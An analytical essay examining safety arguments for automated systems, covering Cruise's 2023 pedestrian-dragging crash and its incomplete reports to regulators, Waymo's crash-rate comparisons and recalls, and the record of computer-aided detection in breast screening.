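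San Francisco's transport agencies had asked for a slower expansion that would keep the cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours. They reported 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars in seven months of 2022, most of them by Cruise, and described cars that had blocked a fire engine and run over a fire hose. The commission found these incidents concerning but called them "anecdotes", and set no limits on hours, area or fleet size.

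The city had also calculated that Cruise's rate of injury collisions was far above the national average. The commission answered that 790,000 miles was too little driving to support this, that a national average was the wrong comparison for city streets, and that three of the four collisions happened with a safety driver aboard. These are good objections, but they also apply to the commission's own evidence. The commission was encouraged that Cruise had reported just five collisions, none with injuries, under one of its several permits. It also wrote that no reported incident had caused bodily harm, but the appendix to its resolution includes a June 2022 crash of a driverless Cruise car after which people in both vehicles received medical treatment. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) had already objected that the draft's favourable view of the record "lacks foundation".

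The commission also had a third option, because Cruise already had permission to charge for rides anywhere in the city, at any hour, with a safety driver in the car. If the commission had refused the request, San Francisco would still have had paid robotaxis with a person ready to brake.

A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck and the car's passenger was hurt. The DMV asked Cruise to cut its active fleet in half (Koopman, 2024).

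### The collision of 2 October

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed what happened next from two reports that Cruise had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light changed, both set off towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A woman stepped into it against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane first, and the car's software predicted that she would be clear by the time it arrived, so it kept accelerating. California requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

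Oncoming traffic then blocked her way, and she stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 miles per hour, and its driver later fled. The Cruise car had been tracking both her and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for that possibility. After the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car lost track of her.

The pedestrian entered the Cruise car's lane about 0.8 seconds before the second impact, some 21 feet ahead of the car. Exponent found that the car would have missed her if it had started braking then. It sent the brake command half a second later, hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and ran over her with its left front wheel. Cruise nevertheless wrote in January 2024 that its car had "unavoidably struck her".

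The car stopped less than two seconds after hitting the woman, with her underneath. Its software had classified the collision as a side impact, which it was programmed to respond to by pulling over out of traffic. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car moved off again and dragged her some 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. It stopped when a wheel began to slip against her body, which the software treated as a fault in the car's movement. Otherwise it might have gone on for 100 feet. Remote staff in Arizona had connected while the car was still moving, but too late to stop it. She survived with severe injuries.

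Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have realised the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. A net-benefit calculation should therefore count the dragging as a new harm that a human driver would very probably have prevented, though it is debatable whether a good human driver would have avoided the first contact. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) points out that Cruise could also have prevented the dragging by having its cars wait for a remote operator's confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian.

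### What Cruise told its regulators

A Cruise engineer posted about the dragging to colleagues at 3:45 a.m. on 3 October. More than 100 employees knew about it before the company briefed regulators that morning, according to Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video at the meetings and answer questions, and it assigned nobody to mention the dragging. It met first with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator.

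| Audience | What Cruise told them on 3 October | When they received or saw the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Described the first impact; the video stopped before the second movement | That afternoon |
| DMV | Cruise believes it played the full video over a bad connection; the DMV recalls footage that ended when the car first stopped | 13 October |
| CPUC | A phone call that left out the dragging | 19 October |
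| City transport, police and fire officials | Played the full video and answered questions about the second movement | That afternoon |
| Journalists | A video that ended before the Cruise car hit her | Cruise never showed it to them |

NHTSA's rules also required a written account of events before, during and after the crash. The first report omitted the dragging. A paralegal who did not know about it wrote the draft, and a senior lawyer and the communications director approved it. The ten-day report also left out the dragging. Cruise included it only in the third report, in November, after GM pressed for it.

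The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said that the cars might not respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians and that Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement, which the department had learned about from another government agency. Cruise then stopped driverless service in every city and recalled 950 cars to change their software. The chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24 percent of its staff.

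Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours, which counts in its favour because a company trying to hide the dragging would be unlikely to do that. However, employees recalled hearing that a colleague was relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. The firm's lawyers interviewed 88 Cruise employees and contractors but none of the regulators.

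The federal government reached a harsher conclusion. IoT World Today reported in January 2024 that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating Cruise. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over its incomplete crash reports. In November it admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Companies sometimes make such admissions to avoid a trial, but this one is hard to reconcile with the view that Cruise was merely disorganised.

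Cruise also paid the injured woman about $10 million and paid a fine to California, according to *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers*, a document submitted to the Oregon legislature. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing its cost and growing competition.

### The condition nobody stated

The safeguard in Cruise's case was that regulators would monitor the cars and could suspend them. This tacitly assumed that Cruise would give the regulators full and accurate information. The CPUC came close to admitting this in August, when it wrote that its reporting rules might not give it enough information to spot emerging safety problems. It approved the expansion anyway and planned to improve the rules later.

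The reporting rules may also have left gaps. Cruise read them as requiring the DMV's collision form for cars on a testing permit but not for those on a commercial permit, so under that reading a company had less to report once it moved to full service. When NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 October, it listed four incidents involving pedestrians, two of which had appeared only on social media.

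Accurate information would not have been enough, either. NHTSA received the full video on the afternoon of 3 October but didn't open its investigation for almost two weeks. Someone with the power to act quickly has to watch the video. City officials saw the dragging on the first day and asked about it, but the CPUC had refused the city any say over where and when the cars could run.

Defenders of Cruise can correctly reply that one crash is weak evidence about a rate. Cruise counted this as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere between one in 900,000 miles and one in 200 million. But the same uncertainty applies to the clean record before the crash, so anyone who dismisses the crash for this reason cannot also treat that record as proof of safety.

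A single crash can also reveal a design fault. Cruise's cars shared their software, so any of them might have moved off in the same situation. The chief executive called the collision an "extremely rare event" and kept the fleet running, which exposed the public to a known fault for another three weeks.

The other reply is that the safeguard worked, because the DMV suspended the permits 22 days after the crash, with severe consequences for the company. The regulation was enforced, but the DMV had to learn the crucial fact from another agency, and a less visible crash might have produced no such tip. Koopman thinks that Cruise had to shut down mainly because of how it communicated, and that one such crash is not a reason to stop developing driverless cars. If that is right, full disclosure on the first morning might have helped Cruise's own argument, because Cruise could have fixed the software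 sooner and perhaps kept its permits.

It is still unknown whether Cruise's cars were safer than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* gives a crash rate for Waymo but not for Cruise, because the institute's researchers could get mileage figures only for Waymo.

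## Waymo's crash record and the limits placed on it

Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, publishes the mileage figures that researchers lacked for Cruise. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, compared with the one million miles that Cruise relied on in 2023. This record is the strongest evidence so far that driverless cars can be safer than people. The argument that rests on it runs:

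1. People driving on the same streets injure others at a rate that researchers can measure.
2. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer crashes that injured anyone.
3. New software, new cities and new kinds of road will not change this much.
4. Waymo's internal reviews and its regulators will catch the faults that remain.
5. Therefore, Waymo should keep expanding.

Waymo publishes evidence for the first two premises. The third depends on an unstated condition, because the record comes from past software on ordinary streets in five areas. Waymo judges separately whether its cars are "safe enough" before releasing new software, and doesn't treat the record as proof that they are. It cites RAND's study in response to people who would rather wait for perfect technology. The remaining risk falls on passengers and on everyone near the cars, including road crews and schoolchildren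 who never chose to ride in one.

### How to build a human benchmark

Waymo reports far more crashes than an ordinary driver does. Federal rules long required it to report almost any contact, and in 41 percent of its reported collisions neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour. People rarely report such minor contact to the police. Waymo therefore focuses its comparisons with human drivers on crashes that are recorded fairly reliably for both, such as those that injure someone or set off an airbag.

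The human figures come from state police records and mileage counts for the same counties. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven few miles. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's tally counts each of its cars that crashes, so it should be compared with a figure like 3.3. Using 1.9 would make human drivers look more than 40 percent safer than they are.

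The next adjustment is for where in a city the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles in the quiet parts of a city and 6 in the busy parts, and do three-quarters of their driving in the quiet parts. Their city average is 3. If a robotaxi fleet does three-quarters of its driving in the busy parts, human drivers with the same mix of streets would have 5. A fleet with 4 crashes per million miles would therefore be safer than human drivers on the streets it uses, even though its rate is above the city average.

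Finally, Waymo corrects for crashes that people never report to the police. The federal regulator, NHTSA, estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police-reported figure by 0.68, which raises it by 47 percent. It makes no such correction for crashes involving serious injuries or airbag deployments, which if anything favours the human drivers.

The result is still approximate. For example, the mileage data don't include the time of day, and crash rates are higher late at night. If Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving late at night than people do, the benchmark is too low and Waymo's real advantage is larger.

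### Waymo's own results

Waymo publishes the percentage reduction for each kind of crash and the number of crashes avoided, which together give the underlying counts. Its charts show confidence intervals only as bars, so the intervals below are calculated from those counts. The calculation assumes that Waymo's crashes vary randomly and that the human benchmark is exact.

| Crashes to June 2026 | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
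|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |

The intervals are narrow enough to rule out chance. They don't cover errors in the benchmark, but a large error would not reverse the result. If people reported every injury crash to the police, the 47 percent correction for unreported crashes would be unnecessary. Without it, the expected number of crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and the reduction from 82 to 74 percent.

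The gains also reach people outside the cars. Waymo had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had 93. It had 9 that injured cyclists, compared with 65 for human drivers, and 8 that injured motorcyclists, compared with 43. These figures show no transfer of risk from passengers to pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists.

Kusano and colleagues published an earlier version of this comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covers 56.7 million miles and sorts crashes into eleven types. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, the cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92 percent fewer with pedestrians. A still earlier study, at 7.1 million miles, found 80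 percent fewer injury crashes. Mileage has since grown almost 40-fold, and the reduction in injury crashes has barely changed. This is reassuring because a reduction due to early luck would have shrunk.

Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covering about 25 million miles, Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Compared only with drivers of model year 2018 to 2021 cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. Modern safety equipment therefore explains only a small part of Waymo's advantage, which answers much of Koopman and Widen's objection to comparing new automated cars with human-driven cars that average 12 years old.

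### The Insurance Institute's study

Waymo's researchers chose the methods behind most of these results, so an outside check matters. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published one in July 2026, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The study used crash reports that automated-vehicle companies filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024, which covered 977 incidents after duplicates were removed. Excluding incidents that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash left 736.

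The researchers then read each company's description of what happened and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a well-known name. They counted the "maybe" cases as yes, which raises the driverless cars' crash count. Only 159 incidents passed, and 64 of those involved a Waymo car with no driver. Because this test already excludes crashes that people would not report, the researchers compared the 64 directly with police records, without correcting for unreported crashes.

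Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06, over about 222 billion miles. That is 68 percent fewer for Waymo, with a 95 percent interval of 60 to 75 percent. Crashes with injuries were 81 percent lower, with an interval of 68 to 89 percent. The results by city, for crashes of any severity, were:

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
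|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

The Austin figure is almost no evidence of whether Waymo's cars crash more or less often than human drivers. With two crashes in 555,000 miles, the true rate could be anywhere from about 87 percent below the human rate to nearly four times that rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark.

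Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco than its benchmark for human drivers, but most of that gap comes from the benchmark itself. In IIHS's data, human drivers had 1.33 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 1.73 in Los Angeles. Dividing by 0.68 to account for unreported crashes gives 1.96 and 2.54, almost the same as Waymo's benchmarks of 1.95 and 2.49. The same calculation for San Francisco gives 1.87, but Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71.

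Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area, including Oakland and the suburbs, because federal mileage data come in that form. During their study period Waymo's cars drove roughly within the city itself, and Waymo's benchmark gives extra weight to the parts of the city its cars use most. That benchmark is probably more accurate, but Waymo's current San Francisco rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is still 64 percent below the more cautious figure of 1.87.

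The study is independent, but it relies on mileage supplied by Waymo and crash descriptions written by the companies. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to decide from such descriptions which vehicle had hit the other. In 26 crashes, data on the points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model agreed in only seven, apparently because it followed the company's wording. Human readers may be less swayed by that wording, but the IIHS findings about who hit whom deserve more caution than the totals.

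The institute's main complaint is that companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not how far they drive. It counted 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise's cars and 10 involving those of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but could not tell whether either number was high. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that counts without mileage reflect both how well a system drives and how much it drives. David Harkey, the institute's president, concluded that the present data collection "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

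For the same reason, Waymo's record isn't evidence that its competitors are safe. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crashes per million miles in San Francisco and found that Waymo's rate was below the human benchmark and Cruise's was well above it, though Cruise had reported only about 750,000 driverless miles.

### Empty cars, rear-end crashes and deaths

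A robotaxi on its way to pick up a passenger has nobody inside to get hurt, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty when they crashed. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42 percent of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes cause injury.

Waymo replies that its figures count injuries to anyone in the crash, including people in other vehicles, and that airbags go off whether or not the car is empty. The airbag reduction is 82 percent, the same as for injuries. In the IIHS counts, 15 of the 33 occupied cars had crashes with a known or possible injury, compared with 6 of the 31 empty ones. If the empty cars had produced injuries as often as the occupied ones, the total would have been about 29 instead of 21. Empty cars therefore exaggerate the benefit, but the adjusted rate of 0.58 per million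 miles is still about 61 percent below the human rate.

Empty cars also add traffic, and Teoh and colleagues warn that the extra miles could reduce or reverse the safety gain. Waymo answers that it would have to increase total travel by more than 80 percent to cause a net rise in crashes. That understates its case, because at 18 percent of the human injury-crash rate, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

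Waymo's cars have had 88 rear-end collisions that caused injury, about half the 169 that people would have had driving the same distance. These collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, compared with about a sixth in the human benchmark, which raises the suspicion that the cars brake in ways that surprise the drivers behind them. But the share is high mainly because other kinds of crash have fallen much more.

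Teoh and colleagues counted rear-end crashes separately by whether Waymo's car was the striking or the struck vehicle. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead twice, a rate 91 percent below that of human drivers. Other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars from behind 13 times, a rate 40 percent below the human one, with an interval from 65 percent lower to 3 percent higher. Jang, using contact data from all the companies, found that driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them. The driverless cars were not stationary at impact unusually often, which is some evidence that they were not provoking these crashes by stopping abruptly. Drivers behind a Waymo therefore probably benefit less than pedestrians do, but there is no good evidence that they are worse off than drivers behind a human-driven car.

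If a Waymo stops in the road and two other vehicles hit each other while avoiding it, Waymo leaves the crash out of its comparison, because police data don't list vehicles that made no contact. The rule treats Waymo and human drivers alike, but if Waymo's cars often stopped in awkward places, the comparison would miss the crashes that resulted.

There is much less evidence on deaths. Human drivers in the IIHS data were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would be expected to have 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles, and would have none about a third of the time. Over 271.3 million miles, the expected number is about six. Waymo counts three crashes with serious injury or death, so at most three of the crashes it has classified were fatal. Human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 15 percent of the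 time.

Waymo accepts that its cars have driven too few miles to show a reduction in deaths, and it publishes no separate figure for them. It instead cites a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Serious injuries and simulated crashes are both surrogates for deaths, though a 95 percent fall in serious injuries is close to the strongest evidence a surrogate can provide.

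Critics also object that human drivers are too low a standard. Streetsblog USA (2026) reported the IIHS study under a headline to that effect. Teoh and colleagues agree that having fewer crashes than people does not make a deployment "safe". Nobody can directly calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. If they crash at 59 percent of the average rate, as the share of fatal crashes involving alcohol would suggest, Waymo's crash rate would still be 46 percent lower than theirs on the IIHS figures. That advantage is smaller than Waymo's advantage over the average driver, but much larger than the 10 percent in RAND's scenario.

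### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around one. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month, covering an estimated 2,000 cars (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

The Austin school district then sent the regulator a list of 19 such incidents. Five came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Michigan Public (2025) reported that in one case the car passed while a student was still in the road.

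Waymo filed a recall on 10 December to cover a software update that it had finished installing across its fleet on 17 November. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the fault, in which cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus would set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its arm. Waymo considered the fixes sufficient. It refused the Austin school district's request to stay off the roads around schools at drop-off and pick-up times, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

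The violations continued. Education Week (2026) reported that by January 2026 the district had documented 23, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, had opened its own inquiry. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 cars to find out whether the fix was adequate. According to the regulator's filing, quoted by Bot Mutiny (2026), "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025.

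The regulator has issued a query, not a finding. Although most of the incidents came after the update, the rate per mile may well have fallen, because the regulator counted over a longer period after the update than before it and Waymo's fleet was growing. Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citation since March. That is relevant, but citations are only a proxy for violations, since they depend on a camera or a police officer catching the car. The incidents do show that the update failed to remove the fault, although Waymo had told both a school district and a regulator that it would.

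These incidents affect Waymo's crash figures only if the car hits something, so passing a bus while a child is in the road counts the same in an injury rate as stopping correctly, as long as no one is hurt.

### Closed freeway lanes

On 18 May 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on California freeways. The state's DMV, which had suspended Cruise, imposed restrictions on Waymo and required corrections. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars, some of which had driven past signs closing a ramp, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

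Eight more incidents involving closed lanes occurred between 1 October and 6 November. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that three more followed on 9 November. Three Waymo cars entered the same construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame that week. Another car tried to get past police who were deliberately slowing traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder.

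On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from carrying passengers or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. It had determined that the company's driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where crews were at work. The order will stay in force until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. It had been driving on them in five of its 13 areas, Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

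On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no related collisions or injuries, but it had no permanent fix by the end of the month and was keeping the cars off freeways as a temporary remedy. The other concerns intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision that occurred after an obstruction came between a Waymo car and the officer directing it, and Waymo had updated the software by 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

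### Can the average and the "imminent hazard" both be right?

They can, most simply because they concern different roads. Waymo leaves freeways out of its safety data because it has too few miles on them, and the IIHS study excludes them too. The 82 percent reduction therefore applies to city streets and gives no direct evidence about how the cars behave at a closed freeway lane. Anyone who cites it against the DMV's order is relying on premise 3, that good driving in one setting carries over to another.

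They would be compatible even on the same roads, because a rare danger adds little to a large total. Eleven incursions in 40 days is a pace of about 100 a year. If one incursion in 100 killed a road worker, a rate chosen only for illustration, that would be one death a year. Adding one or two such deaths to Waymo's three crashes with serious injury or death would still leave the company more than 90 percent below the human figure of 58. But road crews would face a new danger from a known fault, and the pedestrians whom Waymo's cars spare elsewhere are mostly different people. Koopman and Widen describe this kind of risk transfer.

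The crash record is also an average over past software, though more than 80 percent of its miles were driven after the end of 2024, while the DMV was asking what the current software would do at the next closure. The restrictions imposed in May and the June recall had already failed to stop the incursions. Three cars in one closure also illustrate that the whole fleet is prone to the same mistakes.

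Without knowing how often human drivers enter closed lanes or pass stopped school buses, nobody can show that Waymo does either more often than people. But a regulator can correct every Waymo with one order, which it can't do with careless drivers. That is a good reason to act on a recurring fault, even if people have the same fault.

The DMV also chose a narrower remedy than it had with Cruise. It barred Waymo from freeways, where the faults occurred, but let it keep driving on the streets where its record is good. The order may still make some trips less safe, because some riders will now take the freeway with a human driver. Nobody can yet estimate that effect, since it depends on how Waymo's freeway crash rate compares with human drivers', and Waymo hasn't driven enough freeway miles to publish a rate.

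## Computer readers in breast screening, from 1998 to 2026

Researchers can compare a robotaxi's crash rate with a human driver's because the robotaxi replaces the driver. The software that American clinics began using for breast screening in 1998 instead assisted radiologists. It marked suspicious spots on a mammogram, which is an X-ray of the breast, and a radiologist decided what to do about them, so the software's benefit depended on those decisions.

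Radiologists call this technology computer-aided detection, or CAD. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, approved R2 Technology's ImageChecker in June 1998. The notice from the FDA (1998) contains most of a net-benefit argument:

1. For every 80 cancers that American radiologists find through screening, they miss about 20 until later.
2. With the computer's marks, they find almost 88 out of 100.
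3. The earlier somebody finds a breast cancer, the more likely a cure.
4. The radiologist reads each mammogram first without the marks, and makes the decision.
5. Therefore, clinics should use the marks.

The baseline is one radiologist working alone, and the fourth premise is the safeguard condition. The notice gave no figure for false alarms, so the argument weighed no new harm against the benefit. The risk fell on healthy women whom a false mark would send for more tests, and on women whose cancer the computer failed to mark.

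The second premise requires radiologists to take nearly every correct mark seriously. The FDA estimated that half of the 20 missed cancers look benign and that radiologists overlook the other half. The marks can mainly help with the overlooked ten. Getting from 80 to 88 means catching about eight of them, so the computer also has to mark nearly all ten.

R2 supplied the evidence from its own studies, which covered more than 40,000 mammograms. It later claimed that for every 100,000 cancers that screening detects, ImageChecker could lead to the early detection of another 30,500. In February 2002 the FDA approved a change to a narrower claim. According to BEUDAMED, a database of medical devices, the new claim was that the device could help detect up to 23.4 percent of cancers earlier in women who had also had a mammogram 9 to 24 months before.

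In the same year, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD. Clinics used CAD on fewer than 5 percent of screening mammograms in 2001. By 2008 they used it on 74 percent of those in the Medicare population.

### Two studies of ordinary clinics

In 2007 Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues published a study of CAD in everyday use. They linked cancer registries to records of 429,345 mammograms of 222,135 women, taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 clinics in Washington State, New Hampshire and Colorado. Seven of the clinics started using CAD during those years, so the researchers could compare those clinics before and after.

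In 2015, the radiologist Constance Lehman and colleagues published a larger study of 625,625 digital mammograms from 323,973 women, taken from 2003 to 2009 and read by 271 radiologists. Clinics had used CAD on 495,818 of the mammograms. By then the technology was no longer new to radiologists, and excluding each radiologist's first year with it did not change the results.

In the table, sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whose mammogram the radiologist flagged. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whose mammogram the radiologist did not flag. Both studies counted cancers found within a year.

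| Per 1,000 mammograms | 1998–2002, before CAD | 1998–2002, after CAD | 2003–2009, without CAD | 2003–2009, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 4.06 |
| Of which in situ | 1.17 | 1.57 | 0.95 | 1.19 |
| Recalls for more tests | 101 | 132 | 91 | 87 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |

In situ cancers are abnormal cells that have not spread into the surrounding tissue, and some would never become dangerous. CAD seems to have found more of these, probably because the software was good at marking the specks of calcium that often accompany them. It didn't find more invasive cancers in either study.

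At Fenton's seven clinics, radiologists recalled 31 more women per 1,000 after the switch and did about 20 percent more biopsies. Fenton and colleagues estimated that CAD led to 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each extra cancer found. However, their study could not rule out the promised gain. Only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer, and the 95 percent interval for sensitivity ran from 77 to 89 percent, which includes 88. The researchers thought a firm answer would take about 750,000 mammograms.

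Lehman's study came close to that size. An increase in sensitivity from 80 to 88 percent would raise the odds of catching a cancer by 83 percent. Lehman and colleagues estimated that CAD lowered those odds by 19 percent, with an interval from 40 percent lower to 10 percent higher. That range includes no effect and is far below the promised improvement. They also found no increase in false alarms, so the clearest cost by then was money. Medicare was paying about $7 per mammogram for CAD and many private insurers over $20, for a total of more than $400 million a year.

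CAD may also have led radiologists to miss cancers. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without it, sensitivity was 83.3 percent with CAD and 89.6 percent without. Lehman and colleagues advised caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup and clinics may have used CAD on the harder mammograms.

### Why the laboratory gains disappeared

Much of the early evidence for CAD came from reader studies, in which radiologists interpret a prepared set of scans with and without the computer's help. These sets contain far more cancer than real screening does. Christoph Lee, a radiologist at the University of Washington, says in UW Medicine's *Mammography experts caution against assuming AI's benefit* that a set of 240 scans probably includes 100 cancers, while real screening finds about five in 1,000. The radiologists know this, and they know the study is comparing them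 with a computer, so they look harder for cancer than they normally would.

The mix of cases also hides how many false alarms CAD would cause in real screening for each extra cancer caught. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, published in 2003, reports a study in which 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms that other radiologists had passed as clear. Of these, 31 belonged to women who later developed cancer. CAD raised the share of cancers the radiologists caught from 32 to 42 percent, and the share of healthy women they recalled from 17 to 24 percent. That is about two false alarms for each extra cancer in this set. With five cancers in every 1,000 women, the same changes would produce about 140 false alarms for each extra cancer, not far from the 157 recalls that Fenton and colleagues estimated from real clinics.

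In the clinic, nearly every mark CAD makes is wrong. On the most optimistic view, CAD would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women. Lehman and colleagues calculated that a radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it. A radiologist who does this all day gets used to dismissing marks, including some correct ones.

Radiologists can also defer too much to the computer, a tendency called automation bias, and may treat an unmarked area as safe. Taplin and colleagues found in a 2006 reader study that radiologists were less likely to judge a visible lesion abnormal when CAD had left it unmarked, unless the lesion contained calcium. If this happens often, the cancers missed this way offset some of the gain from the cancers that the marks reveal.

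The FDA's safeguard was that the radiologist would read the mammogram before seeing the computer's output. This depended on an unstated assumption that radiologists would read as carefully when they knew the computer's help was coming as they did without it, which nobody in an ordinary clinic checks. AuntMinnie's *What lessons can be learned from mammography CAD?* reports that Lee and Joann Elmore, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, think automation bias probably harms judgment when doctors see the computer's opinion before forming their own. It is uncertain how much this bias explains the field results, because neither study observed radiologists at work.

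Some researchers disagreed with the negative findings. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes a 2008 study in which Matthew Gromet found that CAD raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small rise in recalls. Gromet argued that most American practices could not afford a second radiologist for each scan, while CAD was widely available.

Medicare kept paying for CAD long after the first field evidence. It stopped in 2018, according to UCLA Health, and UW Medicine reports that more than 92 percent of American imaging facilities were still using CAD in 2016. Medicare had paid for each use whether or not patients did better, so clinics had no financial reason to find out whether it helped them. Elmore and Lee propose that insurers pay for newer AI tools only while researchers collect evidence on outcomes, and that insurers review that evidence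 periodically.

### The Swedish trial

European programmes usually have two radiologists read each scan, so newer AI has to beat a different baseline. Two readers still miss many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* puts the share that Germany's programme detected between 2011 and 2016 at about 70 percent. Experienced breast radiologists are also scarce, and *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries find double reading hard to sustain. The case for AI is therefore partly about labour:

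1. Two radiologists read every scan, which takes a lot of scarce time, and they still miss cancers.
2. If AI chooses which scans need a second reader and marks suspicious spots, radiologists find at least as many cancers with far fewer readings.
3. Women don't suffer more false alarms or more missed cancers as a result.
4. A radiologist still reads every scan and makes every decision to recall.
5. Therefore, screening programmes should use AI in this way.

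Researchers at Lund University tested this in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish screening sites to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. The trial had charity and government funding, and the AI's developer did not run it.

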